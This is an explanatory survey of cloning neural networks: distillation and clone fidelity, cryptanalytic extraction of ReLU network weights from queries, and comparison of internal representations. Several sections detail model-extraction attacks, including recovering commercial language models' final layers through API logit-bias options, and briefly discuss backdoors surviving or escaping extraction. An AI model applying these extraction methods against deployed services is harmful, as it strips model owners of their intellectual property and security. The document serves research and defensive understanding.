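Both methods train the clone on text that it did not write. Suppose that a clone makes a slip on 1% of tokens that the base network would not have made. About 63% of its 100-token answers will then contain at least one slip, and after a slip the clone has to continue a text unlike those in its training data. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the clone on its own writing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use it as follows:

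1. The clone receives the first 64 tokens of a document and writes a continuation.
2. The base network reads the continuation and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The loss compares the two networks' probabilities at each position and averages the result over all the tokens.
4. Training adjusts the clone, which then writes new text for the next step.

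Tang and colleagues compare probabilities across the whole vocabulary. They also describe a version from the company Thinking Machines Lab that needs less computation and uses only the token the clone generated. The clone's reward is the logarithm of the base network's probability for that token minus the logarithm of its own. If the clone gave the token a probability of 0.4 and the base network gave it 0.1, the reward is about −1.39, and training makes the clone less likely to generate that token in that context.

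### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When a clone can't match the base network exactly, the result depends on how the loss measures the difference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. With p for the base network's probabilities and q for the clone's, they are

- forward KL: Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)
- reverse KL: Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Both are zero when the probabilities match. Minimising the forward KL is the same as minimising the first term of the distillation loss at T = 1, because the two differ only by an amount that does not depend on the clone.

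The table compares two imperfect clones of a model that is almost evenly split between two tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow clone | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad clone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The narrow clone almost never produces token B, which the base network uses half the time. Forward KL penalises this heavily because it weights each token by the base network's probability. The broad clone covers both tokens but puts 30% of its probability on another token that the base network almost never uses. Reverse KL penalises this clone more because it weights each token by the clone's probability. Reverse KL suits on-policy distillation, where the clone's probabilities determine which tokens appear in the text.

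*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds that, at the positions where the two models disagree most, the clone is too narrow and gives too little probability to tokens the base network favours. It ranks positions by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically by averaging the KL divergences from each model's probabilities to the midpoint between them. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) uses forward KL to pick out such neglected tokens. It also checks how much of the base network's probability falls on tokens the clone already ranks highly, to separate small corrections from disagreements about tokens to which the clone gives very little probability.

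### Good scores, imperfect copies

In one experiment by Furlanello and colleagues, the base network misclassified 17.69% of CIFAR-100 test images and its clone 16.69%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 1% of the images.

The true rate of disagreement was probably much higher. The researchers also trained a clone of a clone, and the two clones had error rates of 16.62% and 16.44%. Averaging their predictions reduced the error to 15.39%. Averaging identical predictions would have changed nothing, so the clones must have differed on many images.

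In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled a 56-layer classifier of CIFAR-100 images into a clone with the same design, using only the base network's soft labels. Even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data, the two networks agreed on less than 80% of test images. With little training data, the clone was more accurate than its base network. Adding data made it agree with the base network more often but lowered its accuracy.

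Stanton and colleagues also trained clones of an unrelated base network in the same way, to see how much of this agreement came from copying. When the original base network was an average of several networks, these unrelated clones often agreed with it nearly as well as its own clones did. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) applied similar controls to several network designs and types of data. Distillation often made clones only marginally more similar to the base network than the controls were. Where the effect was larger, a disproportionate share of the extra agreement was on the base network's wrong answers.

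### Which inputs the clone sees

A clone can match the original closely on easy tasks. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on only 200 images, to about 85% accuracy. They then distilled it into a network of the same design using up to about 750,000 images, and the clone gave the same answer as the original on over 99% of test images. The clone had thousands of times more training data than the original, which tightly constrained its answers to match.

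The training inputs also have to resemble the inputs the copier will use the clone on. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, cloned a CIFAR-10 classifier from its hard labels alone. The clone reached 45.5% accuracy when trained on photographs from another dataset, Caltech 101, and 72.0% when trained by the same method on images chosen to fit the base network's classes.

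A copier may not need to query every image, however. Jagielski and colleagues cloned a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways with 250 queries. A clone trained only on the classifier's answers agreed with it on 53.6% of test images, while one also trained on guessed labels for the remaining images agreed on 88.8%.

But more data did not make clones fully match their base networks on CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues trained base networks on half of the dataset, then distilled them on that half, the other half, or both. Clones were more faithful when distilled on the half the base network had not seen than on the half it was trained on, but the best agreement was only about 85%.

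### Why the clone fails to learn the base network's answers

The clones did not fully match their base networks even on their own training data. When trained on the 50,000 synthetic images, the CIFAR-100 clone matched its base network on 95% of training inputs. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the images during training, the match rate fell to 60%.

Lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because the clone had the same design as the base network and would have agreed with it perfectly if given the same weights. Stanton and colleagues tested whether training a 20-layer network could find weights that produced perfect agreement. After 300 passes through the data, the clone agreed with its base network on 79% of training images. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on only 83.3%.

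They then started the clone part of the way towards the solution:

starting weights = λ × base network's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

The clone still settled on a different and worse solution with λ at 0.25 or below, but it reached nearly 100% agreement with λ at 0.375. So the clone could represent the base network's function, but gradient descent could find it only from a starting point close enough to the answer. Someone who has only the base network's outputs can't choose such a starting point.

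Using the base network's *initial* weights did not help. Clones that started from them agreed with the base network on 77.1% of test images, and clones with random starting weights on 77.2%. (Shared starting weights can still matter for the transfer of hidden traits, which a later section covers.)

Random choices during training affect agreement mostly on unusual inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues cloned a network trained on clothing images, using different random seeds from the original lowered agreement on test images by only 0.3 percentage points, but lowered it on adversarial examples from 73.6% to 67.1%. They also point to a theoretical limit for deep networks with random weights. Methods that learn from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need exponentially more examples to copy these networks as depth increases, though trained networks may be easier to copy.

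### Very long training

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, showed how much a clone can improve when it is trained for a long time. They always gave both networks the same crop of each image, and they blended random pairs of images to create new inputs. A blend of two photographs may have no correct label, but the base network still produces an output for the clone to match. The table shows the accuracy of a 50-layer clone on ImageNet. Its base network, which needed about ten times as much computation per image, scored 83.0%.

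| Passes through the data | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 300 | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | 82.31% |

A common shortcut is to compute the base network's answer once per image and reuse it while the clone sees varying crops. This shortcut produced a lower training loss but a less accurate clone, which began to overfit after about 600 passes. A training algorithm called Shampoo took 1,200 passes to reach the accuracy that the usual algorithm, Adam, reached in 4,800.

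Beyer and colleagues say they aimed to match the base network's function, but they report only accuracy. Two networks with their scores, 82.31% and 83.0%, could agree on anywhere from about 65% to 99% of images. Stanton and colleagues tried some of the same methods, including identical inputs for both networks, blended images and longer training. Their clones became more accurate but still disagreed with the base networks on many images.

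### How much each label reveals

The most likely classes carry most of the useful information in a soft label. Jagielski and colleagues cloned a classifier trained on a billion images and measured agreement on the five most likely classes for each ImageNet photograph. A clone trained on all the probabilities scored 96.2%, and one trained on only the top five scored 95.9%. A network trained on ImageNet's labels, without querying the original, scored 95.1%, so the soft labels added only about one percentage point.

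Reducing the label to a single token can do more harm. Tang and colleagues tried on-policy distillation with only the base network's most likely token at each position. All the resulting clones became worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity more than five times as high as before training. They also gave a base network a preference for a certain animal and found that soft labels passed it on more consistently and with less training than sampled text did.

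### Agreement between language models

For language models, the clone that most often matches the original's top token may not be the one that best matches its probabilities. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the clone to predict fixed texts. On text tasks, the fine-tuned clone matched the base network's top token at 94.25% of positions, and the distilled clone at 93.82%. But the distilled clone's probabilities were closer overall to the base network's, with a JS divergence of 0.0147 compared with 0.0172 for the fine-tuned clone. The pattern was the same on tasks that combine images and text, where both clones matched the top token at about 84% of positions.

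But the divergence on text tasks was only 0.0170 before any distillation. On-policy distillation reduced it by about 14%, and fine-tuning slightly increased it. At 94% agreement, the models still have different top tokens at about one in every sixteen positions, so their texts would soon differ if each model always picked its top token.

On-policy distillation made a larger difference in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions about charts. Training on 300 questions cut the clone's average reverse KL from the base network by about half, from 0.47 to 0.23 per token.

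A low KL can also be misleading when the clone writes the text. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined the five tokens that the base network ranked highest at each position. Before the two models came to agree, many of these tokens were equation terms and other pieces of reasoning. Where the KL was low, they were more often obvious continuations of the preceding words. The base network may agree with the clone there simply because the clone's text leaves little choice about what comes next, so agreement at these positions is weak evidence that the clone would reason like the base network from the start.

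### Better base networks are harder to copy

Clones of language models are often much smaller than the base network, and capacity matters more than in the experiments with identical designs. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and distilled many combinations of them. In every case, the KL divergence between base network and clone grew as the base network improved.

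They also fitted a formula for how well the clone predicts real text. In simplified form, it is

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the prediction losses of the clone and the base network, N is the clone's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the base network improves relative to what the clone could achieve by learning directly from text. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

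A better base network lowers the first term but raises the second through g. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, so improving the base network makes the clone worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a mathematical model. Suppose the true function is a sum of four components, each with a coefficient of 1, and a network's squared coefficients can add up to at most 1. A base network that can represent only the first component gives it a coefficient of 1. One that can represent all four gives each a coefficient of ½, which is closer to the true function overall. But a clone that can represent only the first component learns the correct coefficient of 1 from the weaker base network, and learns ½ from the stronger one.

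The study also found that ordinary training on text does at least as well as distillation once the clone has enough data. This seems to contradict Beyer and colleagues, whose distilled clones kept improving long after ordinary training had begun to overfit. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure of the reason, but note that Beyer's image experiments repeated a small dataset many times, while their own experiments mostly used fresh text.

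The formula predicts the clone's performance, not its agreement with the base network. As written, it never gives the clone a lower loss than the base network, yet some large clones in the experiments did beat weak base networks. Someone who wants a capable small model can avoid the capacity gap by choosing a weaker base network, but someone copying a particular model has to use a larger clone or more data.

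## Can the base network's weights be worked out from its answers?

A copier can work out the weights of a small ReLU network from its answers. They send chosen inputs, find where the output changes slope, and solve equations for the weights, without training a clone. Cryptographers study this problem because it resembles finding a cipher's secret key by encrypting chosen messages, and they call it cryptanalytic extraction. The copier can't recover the neurons' original order or scaling, because reordering or rescaling neurons leaves the outputs unchanged.

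### One neuron and two inputs

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As the input moves, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate jumps. In a network with two inputs, the points where a neuron switches form a line, and the output is creased along it like a folded sheet of paper.

Take a network that computes 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 5. The copier knows the design but none of the five numbers. Holding x₂ at 1 and varying x₁ gives these outputs:

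| x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

The output is flat at 5 at first and later rises by 6 per unit of x₁, following the line 6x₁ − 1. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1, so the crease passes through (1, 1). That point is a critical point, an input at which some neuron's sum is zero.

The copier now measures the slopes on both sides of the crease, which are 0 and 0 on the left and 6 and −3 on the right, so the jump is (6, −3). Each number in the jump is an incoming weight times the outgoing weight (2 × 3 and −1 × 3). The outgoing weight is the same in both, so the two numbers have the same ratio as the incoming weights. The copier can set those weights to 1 and −0.5, and the bias must then be −0.5 to make the sum zero at (1, 1).

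The list (1, −0.5) is the neuron's signature, meaning its incoming weights multiplied by an unknown number. The size of that number doesn't matter, since 6·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) is the same function as before, but the sign does, because ReLU passes positive sums and blocks negative ones.

With a single neuron, the sign is obvious because the neuron is off on the side where the output is flat. Suppose the network also adds a second neuron, 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), which is on near (1, 1). The slopes become (4, 4) on the left and (10, 1) on the right. The jump is still (6, −3), but neither side is flat, so the jump could come from a neuron contributing (6, −3) switching on or one contributing (−6, 3) switching off.

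To find out which, the copier raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, which leaves the second neuron's sum unchanged. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0) raises the output by 9, while moving the other way to (0, 2) leaves it unchanged. The first neuron is therefore on at (2, 0). The recovered weights give a positive sum there, 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so their sign is right. If the sum had been negative, the copier would have reversed the signs of both weights and the bias.

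### Removing one layer at a time

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this approach to deeper networks. They recover the first layer, then use it to recover the second, and so on:

1. Find critical points. The copier picks a random line through the input space and compares the slopes at its two ends. If they differ, at least one crease lies between them, and repeated halving locates it.
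2. Compute a signature at each critical point from the jumps in slope.
3. Sort the points. The copier doesn't yet know which neuron, or even which layer, caused each crease. Two points on the same first-layer neuron's crease give the same signature, whereas points from deeper layers usually give results that match nothing else. The copier keeps the signatures that recur.
4. Find the sign of each neuron.
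5. Remove the layer. The copier can now compute its activations for any input and treat them as the inputs to a network with one layer fewer.

Deeper layers are harder because the copier can't set their inputs directly. At any critical point, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, and the weights attached to them have no effect. Each point therefore gives a signature with gaps, which the copier fills from other points. For example, (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and (1, 2, ?, ?, 5) have the same ratio between their first two entries, so they probably belong to the same neuron. Halving the first and combining it with the second gives (1, 2, ?, 3, 5).

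### Why errors build up with depth

To measure a slope, the copier compares outputs at two very close inputs, which loses precision. Carlini and colleagues report an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights. The error grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make the third impossible to recover. They reduce the error by finding more critical points for each neuron and solving for the weights that make its sum zero at all of them, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

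Liu and colleagues, in *Navigating the Deep*, found two problems that better arithmetic doesn't fix. The first is a shortage of equations. If only two neurons are on in layer 1, the activations in layer 2 can vary in only two independent directions near that input. Even if three neurons are on in layer 2, the copier has only two equations for three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of one network, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique answer. By combining the possible answers from pairs of points, they could use at least 90% of the points.

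The other problem is that points from deeper layers sometimes do match. This happens when every neuron in between has the same on or off state at both points, and the copier then finds a convincing signature for a neuron that doesn't exist. To filter out these false signatures, the researchers check where a crease bends. A crease from the layer under attack bends only where neurons in earlier layers switch on or off, and the copier already knows those neurons.

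One wrong sign also usually ruins the recovery of the next layer. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues' method had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to search.

### From a uniqueness proof to eight layers

Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that perfect knowledge of the outputs of a network with sigmoid neurons is enough to determine its design and weights, up to trivial changes. Sigmoid neurons use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked real prediction services using the services' precise confidence scores. Some of the models were simple enough to solve directly. In logistic regression, for example, if p is the confidence score, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, so three queries are enough to find the two weights and the bias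 of a model with two inputs.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters. The extraction took about 3 million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The clone's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on any input in the permitted range. They also recovered networks with two and three hidden layers, but the largest of these had only about 4,000 parameters.

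The copier must be able to choose the inputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1993 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a copier who has only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Even deciding whether a network of three neurons could have produced the list is NP-complete.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search over signs with a test called the neuron wiggle. From a critical point, the copier moves the input slightly in a direction that changes the target neuron's sum much more than the others'. The change reaches the output through the target neuron only if that neuron is on, because ReLU blocks it otherwise. The neuron is therefore probably on at the side of the crease where the output changes more. Other neurons add noise, so the researchers combined the results from 200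 critical points per neuron.

They tested their methods on an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Finding the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. This was not a full extraction because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the experiment assumed that the copier already had the correct signatures, which no one could then reliably obtain beyond the third layer. Hanna Foerster and colleagues had run an attack for more than 36 hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons each without recovering the fourth layer.

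Liu and colleagues then extracted eight-layer networks from start to finish in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron. The relative error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space. But each layer had only eight neurons, and the network trained on digits had about 6,800 parameters.

On the other 27% of inputs, the output can depend on weights that the attack failed to recover. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron B. The copier takes measurements at B's crease, the inputs where B's sum is zero. If A is off at all of those inputs, the weight between A and B has no effect on the measurements, so the copier can't recover it from them. The weight still affects B on inputs that switch both neurons on.

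### Recovering weights from labels alone

Many classifiers return only the winning label, so the copier can't measure slopes. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, instead uses the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The copier finds points on it by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels.

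The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, and it usually bends where it crosses a neuron's crease. In a network with three inputs, the boundary and a first-layer neuron's crease are surfaces that meet along a line. The copier finds this line by measuring the tilt of the boundary on each side of the bend. Many planes contain that line, so the copier needs a second line from the same neuron to determine which plane is the crease. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives the neuron's weights up to scale.

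To find the sign, the method follows the boundary away from the crease in both directions. Neurons in later layers tend to switch sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, because its changes reach them. The method needed 100 to 1,000 points per neuron, and the researchers tested it on trained networks by reading their internal states. Their proof of concept also left out the time needed to group the points by neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, cut the time for grouping 2,000 points from about 847 hours to about a minute.

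Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. They found signs without extra queries by comparing each signature with the boundary tilts already measured. The similarity varies more from point to point on the side where the neuron is on. With 50 points per neuron, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five layers of 128 neurons, although that test supplied the correct signatures.

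For the full attack they used smaller networks, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Trained on | Queries | Same label on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Digits | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| 6 | Digits | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| 4 | Clothing | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| 6 | Clothing | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The random inputs were noise, and a trained clone can do much worse on noise than on real images, as the first section showed. But an attack that sees only labels takes many queries. The four-layer digit network has about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. Carlini and colleagues needed about 30 per parameter for their digit classifier, which had a single hidden layer and returned its raw output.

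### Is label-only extraction polynomial?

The claim that label-only extraction takes polynomial time assumes that the copier can find critical points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. A year before their full attack, the same three researchers disputed this assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They trained networks with 20 layers and measured how often each neuron was on or off for random inputs. Some neurons almost never switched, and the lowest switching probabilities fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron switches on one random input in a billion, the copier needs about a billion random inputs to see it switch once.

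Leaving out a neuron that is almost always off does little harm, but leaving out one that is almost always on distorts the weights the copier calculates for the next layer, because that neuron affects nearly every output. The researchers conclude that the number of queries needed to recover every neuron can grow exponentially with depth, and that recovering every neuron is impossible if one never switches.

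Their solution, cross-layer extraction, avoids recovering such a neuron separately. While a neuron is on, ReLU passes its sum through unchanged. Suppose an always-on neuron computes 2a + 3b from two earlier activations, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies the result by 4, so that it in effect receives 8a + 12b. The copier can find this combined effect at the next neuron's crease without learning the 2, the 3 or the 4. The clone is then correct on every input that leaves the always-on neuron on.

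Recovering the weights of every neuron may take exponentially many queries, but building a clone that matches the base network's answers on all but a tiny share of inputs can take far fewer.

### Other activation functions and convolutional networks

Attacks based on creases can work on functions other than ReLU if those functions also have sharp bends. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that multiply negative sums by a learned number s between 0 and 1, instead of setting them to zero, in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*. If s is 0.25, the neuron in the first example has slopes of (6, −3) on one side of the crease and (1.5, −0.75) on the other. The jump is (4.5, −2.25), which still has the same ratio as the neuron's weights.

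The sign is harder to find because changes now reach the output from both sides of the crease. The researchers find the sign and s together by comparing the network's linear formulas on each side. Their attack also works when the copier sees only the probabilities of the top few classes. Probabilities can replace logits because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

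These attacks don't work on networks that use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because those functions have no creases. Most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, so the attacks don't work on them.

In a convolutional network, each neuron sees only a small patch of the image, and many neurons share the same weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, use these two properties to work out a network's design. Earlier attacks on such networks required the copier to know the design already. The non-zero entries in a recovered signature show the patch size. The distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the network moves the patch at each step, and the number of distinct sets of weights shows how many channels the layer has. The researchers recovered the convolutional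 design of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels.

These networks are small by current standards. One common target is LeNet-5, a digit classifier from the 1990s. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered its two convolutional layers from labels in under 13 hours, using about 2 billion queries.

### Recovering weights by training clones

Training can also recover exact weights if the clone is wider than the base network. The clones in the previous section had the same design as their base networks, and gradient descent reached different solutions. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training several clones with about four times as many neurons per layer, which makes it much easier to reach an error close to zero.

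If a wide clone matches the base network perfectly, it must contain each of the base network's neurons at least once. Its other neurons are duplicates, cancel one another out, or make a trivial contribution such as a constant. The neurons that cancel out or contribute trivially differ from clone to clone, while copies of the base network's neurons appear in every clone. The researchers therefore group similar neurons across the clones, discard small or inconsistent groups, merge each remaining group into a single neuron, and train the resulting network a little more.

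This method works with all common activation functions, including smooth ones, and the copier doesn't need to know each layer's width. The recovered layers were less than 10% wider than the originals. Unlike distillation, the method aims to recover the base network's neurons. A slightly inaccurate clone can still be a useful classifier, but its neurons may not correspond to the base network's.

The method fails if the training inputs don't constrain the weights enough. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons and 407,000 parameters by querying it on its 60,000 training images. The clones reached a low training error, but their weights were wrong. Rotating the images, flipping them or adding noise between −1 and 1 to each pixel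 barely helped.

Adding only positive noise to some copies of the images and only negative noise to others worked almost perfectly. The researchers think that ordinary noise mostly cancels out across 784 pixels, so each hidden neuron's sum hardly changes and the clones learn little about its weights. Noise of a single sign changes the sums much more. They also stitched together pieces of nine images, which let them recover the weights of a 512-neuron network trained on only 5,000 images.

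Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined the two approaches. They first recovered as many weight directions as they could, then trained the rest of the clone on the base network's labels while keeping the recovered weights fixed. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the clones gave the same label as the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, which was better than distillation alone. The extraction stage required access to the base network's gradients, activations and weights, not just its answers.

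Their experiments also show why agreement between a clone and the original is poor evidence that the clone's weights are right. When they withheld the base network's weights from the sign-finding step, it got more signs wrong, yet the finished clones of small test networks still agreed closely with the originals. Labels also can't fully determine the last layer, because doubling all the logits, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which is largest.

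### The last layer of a language model

Researchers have recovered the final layer of some commercial language models. This layer computes scores, called logits, for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the hidden size. Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used this difference in length to recover the layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

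Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden size of two, and its third logit is always the sum of the other two. Three prompts might give the logits (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 2, 5). Each list has three numbers, but all the lists lie in a plane, which shows that the hidden size is two. For a real model, the copier collects more lists of logits than the hidden size and counts how many independent directions they span.

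These directions also determine the final layer's weights up to a symmetry. If W is the weight matrix and h the short list, then for any invertible matrix A,

Wh = (WA)(A⁻¹h)

The copier can't tell W from WA, because the layers below could be producing A⁻¹h instead of h.

The commercial interfaces returned only the scores of the top few tokens, but they let users raise any token's score. The researchers used this option to bring each token into the top few in turn. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which had hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

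In the same month, Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta used the same property to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096. But the final layer is a single matrix, and the layers below it do most of the computation. Liu, Ma and colleagues' September 2026 review of weight-recovery research covers attacks on fully connected and convolutional networks, but none on a transformer's inner layers.

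### Hidden faults and practical limits

A clone with exactly recovered weights is equivalent to a copied file, except that its neurons may be ordered and scaled differently. It even keeps a backdoor whose trigger the copier never saw.

But a copier who can only send queries can't be sure that the recovery is complete. Suppose the narrow bump in the output of the first section's network lies between x = 7 and x = 8. A search that compares the slopes at x = 5 and x = 10 finds a slope of 6 at both and stops, so it misses the bump. A search can miss a backdoor in the same way if the backdoor depends on a neuron that almost no input switches on. Attacks that drop such neurons, or treat them as permanently off, would produce a clone that matches the original on nearly every input but lacks the backdoor.

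Several other requirements keep exact recovery far from large deployed models:

- The copier must be able to send any list of numbers as an input. Language models accept only tokens, so the copier can't move an input by a millionth.
- The network must calculate very precisely. Most of these attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, whereas large models commonly run at 16 bits or fewer. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, so rounding would hide the tiny differences that the copier needs to measure.
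- The activation function must have sharp bends. Expand-and-Cluster avoids this requirement, but it has to train clones several times wider than the original to almost zero error.
- The number of queries must be affordable. Even at 30 per parameter, the rate for the digit classifier with one hidden layer, a model with a billion parameters would take 30 billion queries. The label-only attacks on deeper networks needed thousands of times as many per parameter.

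## Does the clone compute its answers in the same way?

Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, as the first section showed with networks of two neurons. In practice, clones seem to keep some of the base network's internal mechanisms and lose others. DistilGPT-2, a much-studied clone of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, can still complete a range of years correctly but can't identify who is being given an object. Researchers have several tools for comparing the insides of two networks, but all of them can give misleading results.

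### Pairing neurons

Neurons in two separately trained networks have no common order, so the fifth neuron in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) recorded each neuron's activations on the same images and paired neurons across the two networks by how strongly their activations correlated.

Matching neurons by correlation works even when they have been rescaled as well as reordered. In the first section's example, neuron 1 gives 0, 1 and 3 at x = 0, 1 and 2, while neuron 2 gives 3, 2 and 1. The rescaled version of neuron 1 gives 0, 10 and 30. Its correlation is exactly 1 with the original neuron 1 and −0.98 with neuron 2, so the method correctly matches it to neuron 1.

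Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. Some neurons in the first layer correlated almost perfectly with a neuron in another network, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. The matches were closest in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Requiring every neuron to have its own partner often made the poor matches much worse. One possible reason is that one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a partner.

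If every neuron in one network had an exact match in the other, reordering one network's neurons would make the two networks the same apart from scale. Git Re-Basin, a method that Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2022, searches for the best reordering and then averages the two networks' weights. For some very wide image classifiers, the averaged network works about as well as the originals.

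### Comparing whole layers with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without pairing their neurons. For each network, it measures how similar the layer's activations are on every pair of inputs. It then scores how well the two networks' similarities agree, from 0 to 1. Let X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after shifting each column to average zero. Then

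CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The layers can have different numbers of neurons. Reordering the neurons, or multiplying all of them by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged.

Multiplying only some neurons' activations does change CKA. Suppose a layer's two neurons give (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) on four inputs. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten doesn't affect the network's outputs, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.71. Setting the new layer's second neuron to zero on every input may change the outputs, yet the CKA between the layer with and without that neuron is above 0.9999. CKA mostly reflects the neurons that vary most, whether or not later layers use them.

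### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher cuts both networks at some layer, connects the front of network A to the back of network B through a small linear layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as B, then the front of A produces the information that the back of B uses, in a form that a linear map can translate.

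In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used a linear layer to join the front part of one CIFAR-10 classifier to the back part of another that differed only in its random starting weights. The error rose by no more than about 3 percentage points wherever they cut the networks. It rose by up to 5 points when they joined ImageNet networks trained with labels to networks trained without them. An untrained front part did far worse, especially with a late cut, so the linear layer wasn't just learning the task by itself. Front parts trained on more images improved the networks they were attached to.

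*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training the linear layer. Task loss matching adjusts the layer to make the combined network's outputs correct, while direct matching makes the translated activations as close as possible to B's own. With task loss matching, a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network kept nearly all its accuracy at most of the cuts and 80% of it at the worst one. Direct matching failed badly at several layers. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers forced 80–90% of the entries in the linear map to be zero. This suggests that neurons correspond partly in groups, not only in one-to-one pairs.

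None of these networks was a clone of another. Unrelated networks that do the same task can often be stitched together, so a successful stitch between a clone and its base network is poor evidence that cloning has copied anything.

### Compatible activations, different information

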